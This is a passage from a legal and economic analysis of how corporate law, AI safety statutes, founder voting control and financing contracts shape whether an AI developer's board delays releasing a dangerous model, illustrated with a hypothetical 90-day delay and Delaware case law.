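Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit* (2023) reported that Laster still dismissed the shareholders' whole suit on March 1, 2023, because the claims against the directors failed and the shareholders had no good excuse for not asking the board to sue.

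### When safety staff report a dangerous capability

Suppose the safety team at the $500 billion company finds, two weeks before release, that the new model can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and tells the chief executive. If the chief executive kept the finding from the board so that the release could go ahead, that would probably breach the duty Laster recognized, and exculpation would be no defense.

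The directors' legal position depends partly on the oversight they set up beforehand. For a company that sells only AI models, the risk of catastrophic misuse is about as central as the risk of listeria was for Blue Bell. If the company's board had no safety committee, no scheduled reports and no way for staff to warn it, a plaintiff could make much the same claims about it as the shareholder made about Blue Bell's board. The argument would be harder to make against a company like Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

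Once the finding reaches the directors, they must respond, but the law leaves the choice of response mostly to them. They could wait 90 days or release the model with restrictions. They could also question the team, honestly disagree with it and release on schedule. Courts presume that directors respond to warnings in good faith, and Zurn cited earlier decisions holding that a failed attempt to fix a problem generally does not show bad faith. The board would face a serious risk of liability if it knew the finding was serious and deliberately ignored it.

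A plaintiff would also have to connect the warning to the harm that followed. Under the current test, as described in Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and relate closely to the resulting harm, and the directors must consciously ignore it. If the board ignored the report on biological weapons, and criminals then used the model to break into a bank's computers, the report would probably not be related closely enough to the break-in to count as a red flag.

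Delaware judges also separate business risk from the risk of breaking the law. In 2026 Zurn quoted a 2022 opinion, according to which no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Food and aircraft makers must follow detailed federal safety rules, so a board that ignored safety also ignored legal compliance. Without comparable rules for AI, a dangerous capability is largely a business risk, even if it threatens the company's survival, but AI safety statutes turn part of that risk into a legal one.

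The duty protects the company, so harm to outsiders matters only to the extent that it hurts the company through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or collapse. In the example, 95% of the harm falls on people on whose behalf shareholders cannot sue. The settlement money in the first Boeing case went to Boeing. Crash victims' families were compensated through other channels, including $444.5 million that Boeing owed them under a 2025 agreement with the Justice Department.

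### Breaking the law for profit

In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Shareholders accused Massey's directors and officers of failing to make the company obey mine-safety rules. Strine, who heard the case as a vice chancellor in 2011, thought the shareholders had probably stated a valid oversight claim against the directors, according to the Delaware Business Court Insider (2011). He wrote that no one can be loyal to a Delaware corporation while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

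Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful business, so directors have no authority to choose an illegal course, however profitable. The business judgment rule protects choices among lawful options. A director who approves a violation because it will earn more than the fine cannot use that calculation as a defense, and the plaintiff can use it as evidence that the violation was deliberate. Section 102(b)(7) also expressly denies exculpation for a knowing violation of law.

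Massey's shareholders never won a judgment on these claims. Strine refused to block the company's sale to Alpha Natural Resources, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. In the sale, shareholders exchanged their Massey shares for cash and Alpha stock. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must normally keep the shares until the suit ends. In 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case because the sale had ended the plaintiffs' right to sue, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*.

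### What the AI safety statutes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they take those risks into account when deciding whether to deploy a model.

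A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

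A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. But the law sets no level of danger above which the developer must wait, and gives no official the power to stop a release. Whether a developer has to delay depends on what it wrote in its own framework.

New York and Illinois adopted the same approach. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois act's framework duty begins a year later. Large developers must then also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and must publish the findings, a requirement that neither of the other states imposes.

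| Law | Duty to follow own framework begins | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

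All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

California and Illinois also regulate what information reaches the board. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a danger. But a quarter is about as long as the delay in the example, so a warning filed just after one quarterly report could reach the board three months later, when the model is already on sale. A board that wants to hear such warnings before release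 has to ask for more than the statutes require.

### A $1 million fine and a $4 billion delay

Suppose the company's framework commits it not to release a model with this biological capability until it has tested specified safeguards, and the tests take 90 days. Releasing the model at once would save $4 billion and risk a $1 million fine in California. If all three states were enforcing their framework duties and each imposed its maximum fine for a first violation, the total would be $3 million, less than 0.1% of the cost of waiting. The laws do not explain how to count violations, and a court might find several in one release, but it would take 4,000 violations at $1 million each to match the cost of the delay. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the higher figure would have been only 0.25%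 of $4 billion.

Under the principle in *Massey*, directors may not release the model and pay the fine, even if, on these numbers, an immediate release would leave shareholders better off on average. If they know that the release breaks the framework, they are knowingly causing the company to violate a statute for profit. They lose the protection of the business judgment rule and of exculpation, and Delaware law does not let the company reimburse directors who acted in bad faith. Insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate illegality once a court has found it.

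Courts developed the rule for older industries, but it covers statutes and regulations in general, so the argument has to extend it only slightly to apply it to AI.

Shareholders cannot sue under the AI statutes, but they can sue directors for losses that a knowing violation causes the company. If the model does no harm, those losses may be little more than the fine and some legal fees, and few shareholders would sue. If the skipped tests would have prevented the $60 billion accident described earlier, the claim could exceed everything the directors own.

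A binding framework also helps a chief executive who wants to delay a release. Officers have no duty to carry out an unlawful decision, so if the framework forbids the release, the chief executive can tell the board that going ahead would be illegal, without having to argue that the delay benefits shareholders financially.

### How firmly a framework binds

A knowing violation is much easier to prove if the framework names a test, a threshold and a consequence than if it calls only for "appropriate" safeguards. Directors can honestly believe that almost any reasonable set of safeguards is appropriate, and Zurn confirmed that courts do not infer bad faith from hindsight when a director sincerely believed the company was acting lawfully. Companies that realize this have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

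All three laws also let a developer change its existing framework without official approval or a waiting period, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A board that learned that its framework forbade a release could weaken the framework the next day and release the model the day after. An attorney general might argue that the company had to comply with the published version until it published the new one, but the statutes leave this open. The justification must not be misleading, so a company that made the change to save $4 billion could not attribute it to new evidence of safety.

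Where no such statute applies, the board can abandon a published framework at any time, though federal securities law still limits what the company may tell investors about it. A securities suit can sometimes proceed when an oversight suit fails. After a Boeing aircraft lost part of its fuselage in January 2024, a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss a securities class action over the accident, and that case was still pending when Zurn dismissed the oversight suit.

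### Whether oversight suits have become stronger

Many corporate lawyers thought that *Marchand* had begun a tougher period for boards. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) described the first Boeing ruling as the latest in a string that let oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss. More claims have survived since, including one in September 2025 involving the drug maker Teligent (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*).

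A plaintiff who survives that motion can demand evidence and press for a settlement. Ervine notes that Boeing's settlement was among the largest ever in a derivative suit. But the McDonald's plaintiffs lost their case despite winning a new rule, and Massey's shareholders lost theirs when the company was sold.

The second Boeing case is the best test because it involved the same company and the same judge. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines flight at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft, limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month and later listed 97 alleged violations. Shareholders sued again, claiming the board had seen dozens of red flags.

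Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. The directors had discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee created under the earlier settlement had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The reports they received described manufacturing problems and management's efforts to fix them, and many were unrelated to the missing bolts. The reforms had not prevented the accident, but they had helped the board show that it tried to oversee safety, as the duty requires.

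Oversight suits have therefore become more dangerous mainly for boards that make no effort at oversight or cannot document it. The leading AI developers are unlikely to have such boards. The California legislature found that the major developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it, and the new statutes also require regular reports. Directors who read those reports, question the safety team and keep minutes would probably defeat an oversight suit even after a disaster.

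## Dismissal, founder voting control and financing contracts

A chief executive who lawfully delays a model can still lose the job before the delay ends. The delay can also cost the company money that investors promised on condition that the company kept growing.

### The board's power to dismiss

At most large companies, the bylaws let the board remove any officer at any time, with or without cause. A chief executive dismissed without cause may be contractually entitled to severance pay, but courts do not make the company keep them in the job. The directors need only a majority vote at a properly called meeting, so they can act within days, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

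Suppose the directors of the example company estimate the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and expect the 90-day delay to leave shareholders $3 billion worse off on average. They may replace the chief executive for that reason alone, without claiming that the delay was unlawful. A chief executive who is also a director stays on the board, because only shareholders can remove directors, and can keep voting against the release.

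Shareholders usually act more slowly, because replacing directors against the board's wishes normally requires a contested election. That takes months, and a 90-day delay may be over by then. Shareholders' influence comes mostly from directors' expectations about the next election. At a company without a controlling shareholder, such as Microsoft, a cautious chief executive therefore mainly needs to keep the directors' confidence for three months.

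### Ten votes a share

Founders can escape this pressure by holding supervoting shares, which carry more votes than the shares sold to the public. Suppose each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. A founder owns all the Class B shares and no others, and they make up a fraction *f* of the company. The founder's share of the votes is then

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*),

which exceeds one half whenever *f* is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

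Meta comes close to this simple case. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all its Class B stock and roughly 13% of the company, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investor network PRI. The formula gives him 60% of the votes, and the page gives 61%. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), a Meta shareholder that wants one vote per share, also reports about 61% and puts his economic interest at 14%. The Chan Zuckerberg entities that approved Meta's new charter in October 2026 held 56.1% of the votes. The charter's non-voting shares will help preserve the majority, because Meta can issue them without giving anyone else more votes.

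If Zuckerberg held 14% of the example company, the $4 billion delay would cost him $560 million and the other shareholders $3.44 billion. He could impose the whole loss without their consent.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, but neither has a majority alone. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, could delay a Gemini model against other investors' wishes as long as the founders supported him. If the founders disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

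Elon Musk has the most secure position. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus from June 2026, puts his share of the votes after the company's public offering at 82.4%. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, and Musk has enough of the total vote to choose the rest. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, told SpaceX that buyers of its Class A shares would have little or no voice in its governance.

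SpaceX's charter also takes away the board's power to dismiss Musk. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most Class B shares. Overseers of public funds pointed out in a letter that Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, said in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* that the provision is "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

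Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could respond by replacing the directors. Shareholders can act without a meeting, as they did in October, so his dismissal might last only days.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Can the board dismiss the chief executive? | Law governing directors' duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Yes, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | Delaware |
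| Alphabet | Page and Brin together, just over half | Yes, but the founders can replace the board | Delaware |
| SpaceX | Musk, 82.4% | No, only Class B holders can | Texas |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Yes | Washington |

Voting control protects a founder's decision whether it is cautious or reckless. At a 0.2% risk, a controlling founder can wait even though waiting would hurt the other shareholders. At a 1% risk, waiting would benefit both shareholders and the public, but the founder can still release the model, and the other shareholders can only sue or sell their shares. Relying on a founder's voting control for safety therefore means trusting the judgment of the founder and of whoever later acquires the votes.

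### What a controlling shareholder may do with the votes

Shareholders may generally vote in their own interest, but Delaware law places some limits on a controlling shareholder. Vice Chancellor Laster set them out in a 2024 decision about Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, a retailer that Eddie Lampert controlled. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the company's struggling Hometown business. Lampert thought this would destroy value, so he removed two of the directors and changed the bylaws. The new bylaws required 90% of the directors to approve a liquidation in two votes at least 30 business days apart.

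Laster held that a controller owes the other shareholders no duty when refusing to vote for a change or voting against one. But a controller who uses votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Laster reviewed Lampert's intervention under enhanced scrutiny, the test that Newmark and Buckmaster had failed in the craigslist case. Lampert passed because he honestly believed, after studying the plan, that liquidation would hurt the company, and because he chose a limited way to stop it. He still had to pay about $18 million for later buying out the other shareholders at an unfair price.

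These rules apply to Meta and Alphabet. If other investors proposed directors who favored faster releases, Zuckerberg could vote against them for any reason. If Meta's existing board decided to release a dangerous model, he could remove the directors or adopt a bylaw requiring two votes a month apart, much as Lampert did. A court would then ask whether he reasonably believed he was protecting the company. If he honestly estimated the risk at 1%, that would help him, since shareholders gain from the delay at that level. If he believed the risk was 0.2%, expected no indirect benefit and acted only for humanity, he would be knowingly harming minority shareholders.

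A founder who removed cautious directors to release the model would face the same test. A plaintiff would need evidence that the founder knew shareholders would be worse off. A founder who sincerely thought the safety team had exaggerated the danger would probably win.

In March 2025 Delaware further reduced controlling shareholders' exposure by amending section 144 of its corporation statute. They no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care, so gross negligence, which Laster included in his test, now carries little financial risk for them. They can still owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith and improper personal benefits.

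The amendments also created safe harbors for transactions in which a controller has a conflict of interest. Most such deals qualify if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them. A controller's purchase of the whole company needs both approvals to qualify. These safe harbors matter little for a 90-day delay, which is not a deal with the controller. They would matter if, for example, Meta bought an AI developer that Zuckerberg owned privately.

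### Texas law and SpaceX

Neither *Sears Hometown* nor section 144 governs SpaceX, although a Texas judge might find the Delaware case persuasive. In 2025 Texas codified a version of the business judgment rule in section 21.419 of the Texas Business Organizations Code, which presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the corporation's interests and in obedience to the law. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and also prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so gross negligence alone is not enough.

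Few SpaceX shareholders could bring such a case. Texas lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, though shareholders can combine their holdings to meet it. SpaceX set its minimum at 3%, a stake it valued at about $53 billion at the offering price. Delaware has no such minimum, so someone with a single Meta share can sue on Meta's behalf. A federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX warned investors that further challenges were possible.

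SpaceX's bylaws add other obstacles. They send most disputes to a specialized Texas business court, prohibit class actions and waive jury trials.

Under another Texas provision, section 21.401, the general rules on directors' duties do not stop leaders of an ordinary for-profit company from acting for a social or charitable purpose. Musk could therefore explain a delay of Grok more candidly than Zuckerberg could explain a delay at Meta. But the ownership threshold would also block most oversight suits if Musk ignored a safety warning. State attorneys general could still enforce the AI safety statutes, since their authority does not depend on where a company incorporates or who owns it.

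### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's counterpart to Delaware's PBC. The company had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. At the time of the change, Musk was campaigning against OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose.

Nevada requires directors of a benefit corporation to consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment, and to publish an annual report on the public benefit the company creates. xAI's directors no longer had those duties once it stopped being a benefit corporation, though Nevada still allowed them to consider the same effects, as it does for directors of ordinary corporations. The public could not have sued over the old duties, and investors in a company Musk controlled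 had little reason to, so the change probably made little difference to who could stop a release.

xAI's ownership changed more than the legal duties did. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the offering price valued the whole company at nearly $1.8 trillion. If a 90-day delay cost SpaceX a full quarter of AI revenue but prevented a catastrophe that would have destroyed the company, shareholders would break even if the probability of catastrophe were about 0.05%, close to the 0.04% threshold for society in the example.

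The comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's incentive for caution. Investors paid for the AI segment's future growth, so a delay could cost them more than one quarter's revenue, and the rocket business might survive a catastrophe that Grok caused. Still, a shareholder in a large group has more to lose from an accident in one division than someone who owns shares only in that division. SpaceX's shareholders therefore have a financial reason to favor caution, but only Musk has enough votes to act on it.

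### Money that depends on revenue

Investors without votes can still influence a release through the terms of their funding. Anthropic's prospectus describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners. Google and Amazon, two of the company's largest backers, also supply its computing power and resell its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

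In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if the company met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The contracts became public with Anthropic's application to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot calculate whether a 90-day delay would make the company miss one.

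Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Any purchase would reduce the amount left under a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). In mid-2026, Amazon still had $15 billion to provide under a $20 billion facility. That facility's milestones concern computing capacity rather than revenue, so a delay in releasing a model would not necessarily affect the remaining money.

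Under its agreement, the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for equipment. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest, and those issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13%, a difference of $400 million a year on $10 billion of notes. A delayed release would trigger the higher rate only if it led to such a breach.

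OpenAI's investors have also attached conditions to their funding. SoftBank announced in 2025 that it would invest up to $40 billion, but that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. This condition pressured OpenAI to change its legal form rather than its release dates. In 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion after certain conditions were met.

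### Computing bills that continue during a delay

Anthropic must pay its suppliers large sums whether or not it releases a model on time. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the company's minimum spending at $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google. Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use, but only as the suppliers deliver it. The Amazon commitment runs for ten years from May 2026 and averages about $2.75 billion a quarter.

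Broader counts give larger totals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases from Anthropic's October filing. According to EconoTimes, the November version listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, of which $213.8 billion could be cancelled or depended on conditions not yet met. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, a competitor, costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can cancel it.

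Customers have made no comparable commitment to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that they can leave at any time, so weaker demand would quickly reduce the company's margins. A delay could weaken demand if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

Anthropic could afford to wait for a while, though. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and raised more in its November offering. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. Its existing models would keep earning money during a delay, so it would mainly lose the additional sales from the new model.

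### How a missed revenue condition changes the 90-day delay

Suppose an investor will put $30 billion into the example company if its revenue reaches a target by a certain date, and the delay makes the company miss the target. The company doesn't receive the money, but it keeps the shares it would have given the investor, so its loss is the extra cost of raising the money elsewhere.

Assume that replacing the money costs 10% more than the original terms, through a lower share price or higher interest. That adds $3 billion to the cost of the delay. It is about what the company would pay if it borrowed $30 billion for two and a half years at an interest rate four percentage points higher, the same gap as in Broadcom's notes. Waiting now benefits existing shareholders only when

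*p* > (4 + 3)/500 = 1.4%.

| Extra cost of replacing $30 billion | Total cost of delay to existing shareholders | Break-even risk for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| 10% | $7 billion | 1.4% |
| 25% | $11.5 billion | 2.3% |

Society's threshold barely changes, because most of the extra $3 billion goes from the existing shareholders to whoever supplies the new money, so society does not lose the full amount. If all of it is a transfer, society's threshold stays at 0.04%. The gap between the two thresholds widens from a factor of 20 to a factor of 35.

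If the risk is 1%, the funding condition changes the delay's average effect on shareholders from a $1 billion gain to a $2 billion loss. Directors who would have supported the chief executive on financial grounds now have the same kind of reason to find a successor.

### What a contract forbids and what it makes expensive

A revenue condition does not forbid a delay. If the company misses the target, the investor does not have to pay, but the company has not breached the contract. A minimum commitment for computing power does not forbid a delay either, since the company can keep paying for the computers and use them to test the model.

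A company could agree by contract to deliver a new model to a customer or cloud partner by a fixed date. Holding the model back would then breach the contract unless its terms allowed for safety delays. The usual remedy is damages, and a court would rarely order the company to hand over a model that the company considered dangerous. Loan agreements can be harsher, because a lender may be able to demand early repayment after a default, which could endanger a company that has little cash.

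Even a deliberate breach of contract differs from the deliberate lawbreaking in *Massey*. Delaware directors may decide in good faith that the company will do better by breaking a contract and paying damages than by performing it, but they may not violate a statute for the same reason. If a customer contract requires release on Monday and the company's published safety framework, which state law obliges it to follow, requires another month of tests, the board should delay the release and pay the customer damages.

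A chief executive can do the most to protect later safety decisions before the company signs a financing contract. The company could ask for a clause that extends the revenue deadline by the length of any safety delay, which would lower the shareholders' threshold in the example from 1.4% back to 0.8%. If there were a 10% chance of needing the clause, it would be worth 10% × $3 billion = $300 million to the company. An investor would probably want something in return, and might insist on an independent test of whether a delay was really for safety.

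## The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Delaware's statute requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors may therefore delay a model to protect people outside the company, even if they expect shareholders to lose money, and may record both the reason and the expected loss in the minutes. They may also decide against the delay. The people a catastrophe would harm cannot sue over the directors' decision.

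### What the statute requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under section 361, a PBC follows the rest of Delaware's corporation statute except where these sections change it. Shareholders still elect directors, the board can still dismiss the chief executive, and investors can still inspect the company's records.

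A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines this as a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Preventing a catastrophe therefore qualifies. Each company writes its own benefit statement and can later amend it. Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), while its 2026 filings refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

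Section 365(a) requires a PBC to balance shareholders' financial interests, its stated benefit, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people include possible victims of a dangerous model, so even a PBC whose stated benefit was free software for schools would have to consider them.

Section 365(b) limits directors' liability under this duty. Directors owe no duty to people outside the company merely because they would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. A balancing decision also counts as satisfying the directors' duties to the company and its shareholders if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

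Under section 365(c), owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. By default, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation. Directors with an exculpation clause would therefore rarely owe damages for neglecting the public. A company that wanted a stronger duty could provide otherwise in its charter.

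### Choosing or refusing the 90-day delay

At a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, waiting 90 days costs the example company's shareholders $3 billion on average and saves everyone else $19 billion. Minutes recording those figures and a vote to wait for humanity's sake would help a plaintiff in an ordinary corporation, but in a public benefit corporation they would help the directors, because they show the board balancing the interests it has to balance.

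The directors still have to decide how much an outsider's loss matters. Suppose they would give up *w* dollars of shareholders' money to prevent $1 of harm to outsiders. The delay costs $4 billion. It saves shareholders an average of *p* × $500 billion and outsiders an average of *p* × $9,500 billion, so the directors favor waiting when

*p* > 4 / (500 + 9,500*w*).

| Shareholders' money the directors would give up to prevent $1 of harm to outsiders | Risk above which they would wait |
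|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| 1 cent | 0.67% |
| 10 cents | 0.28% |
| 50 cents | 0.08% |
| $1 | 0.04% |

At a risk of 0.2%, the dividing line is 3/19 of a dollar, or about 16 cents. A director who would pay 10 cents votes to release the model, one who would pay 20 cents votes to wait, and section 365(b) protects both. If the delay also causes the company to miss a revenue condition, and therefore costs shareholders $7 billion, the line moves to about 32 cents.

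A director who gave outsiders' interests no weight would not be balancing, and so would breach section 365(a). But that director would vote almost the same way as a colleague who gave those interests one percent of the weight given to stockholders' interests.

Directors who refuse the delay can also appeal to the public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit covers both developing advanced AI and doing so responsibly. A board with that purpose could sincerely believe that waiting would keep a useful research tool from doctors for three months, or let a less careful competitor take the lead. It could then release the model at a risk of 0.2% without saying that it put shareholders first.

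### Selling a PBC

A PBC differs most from an ordinary corporation when it is for sale, because *Revlon* requires an ordinary board selling for cash to get the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

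In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on how PBC directors must handle a change of control, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it had failed to raise enough from investors.

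Two of MPower's lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million of the company's debt into shares, which would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the $15.50 at which MPower had raised money in 2021. Three independent directors hired their own lawyers and bankers, looked for a better offer and approved the deal in March. Holders of more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote, but the company never held one.

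Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price, because that would conflict with their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still apply enhanced scrutiny to the sale of a PBC, which would mean asking whether the directors struck a reasonable balance.

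He did not need to decide that, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to overcome section 365(b). They conceded that the three directors were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. They complained only that the directors should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns shareholders' financial interests alone. In a later brief, they argued that the directors had done no balancing at all, but Cook refused to consider that accusation because it was not in the complaint. The court therefore never examined whether or how the directors had weighed the students' interests. A better-prepared plaintiff could bring a harder case under the statute, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with Cook.

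If the example company is a PBC, its board can choose a buyer who offers $496 billion and promises to wait 90 days before releasing the model over one who offers $500 billion and would release it at once. In a cash sale, the lower offer costs the departing shareholders $4 billion whatever the risk, because they will no longer own the company if a catastrophe comes. At a risk of 0.2%, it spares everyone else, including the new owner, an expected loss of $20 billion. Directors willing to give up at least 20 cents of shareholders' money to prevent $1 of expected harm to others would take the lower offer.

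Shareholders normally vote on a merger, so they could reject the cautious buyer, but they could not make the board accept the other one. Judges might also examine the bargaining. Cook cited a 2014 article in which Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested that courts might review how well directors had maximized the total value of a sale, while deferring to them on how to divide it between shareholders and the public. Under that approach, a judge could ask whether the board had tried to get $498 billion from the cautious buyer, but would let the directors choose between the two buyers.

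### Decisions outside the protection

A director with a large stake in a competitor would not be disinterested and so would lose the protection of section 365(b). At an AI company, directors are more likely to lose it by being uninformed. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about all the interests they have to balance. A board that studied the sales forecasts for a new model but never asked whom it might hurt would therefore risk losing that protection, even though an ordinary corporation's board has no separate duty to study harm to outsiders.

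The level of carelessness a plaintiff must prove is less certain. Cook considered both gross negligence and a stricter test of reasonableness for a change of control, but did not choose between them. A routine product decision would not call for the stricter test, so a shareholder challenging a release or a delay would probably have to show gross negligence.

It is even harder to find a decision so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Cook compared this part of section 365(b) to waste, in which a company gets practically nothing for what it gives up. Suppose the directors believe the risk is 10% and release the model anyway. The expected loss is $46 billion for shareholders and $950 billion for outsiders. But the company gains $4 billion in sales if nothing goes wrong, so the release might not count as waste.

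The statute's words are broader than that. A judge could find that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would take a 10% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe to save 90 days, and could distinguish *Drakes Landing* as a case about the price of a financing. But such a ruling would apply only to directors who admitted to believing the 10% figure. Directors who honestly put the risk at 0.1% would still be protected.

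Caution far more extreme than a 90-day delay could fail the same test. If a board permanently deleted a model worth $100 billion because of a one-in-a-million risk of the catastrophe, it would be giving up that value to prevent an average loss of $10 million, and the company would receive nothing in return.

The protection should also not cover a release that the directors know is illegal. Section 361 leaves the general rules of corporate law in place, including the rule against seeking profit by breaking the law. Directors therefore could not excuse a knowing violation of a state AI safety statute by saying that they had balanced it against the benefits.

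When section 365(b) does apply, it protects more people than exculpation does. Exculpation does not cover an investor who knowingly helped directors breach their duties, but section 365(b) treats those duties as satisfied, so no one can be liable for aiding a breach. Cook also dismissed the claims against Tilden Park and King Street for this reason. A cloud provider that pressed an AI company's board to release a model early would be protected in the same way.

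### A chief executive who acts as an officer

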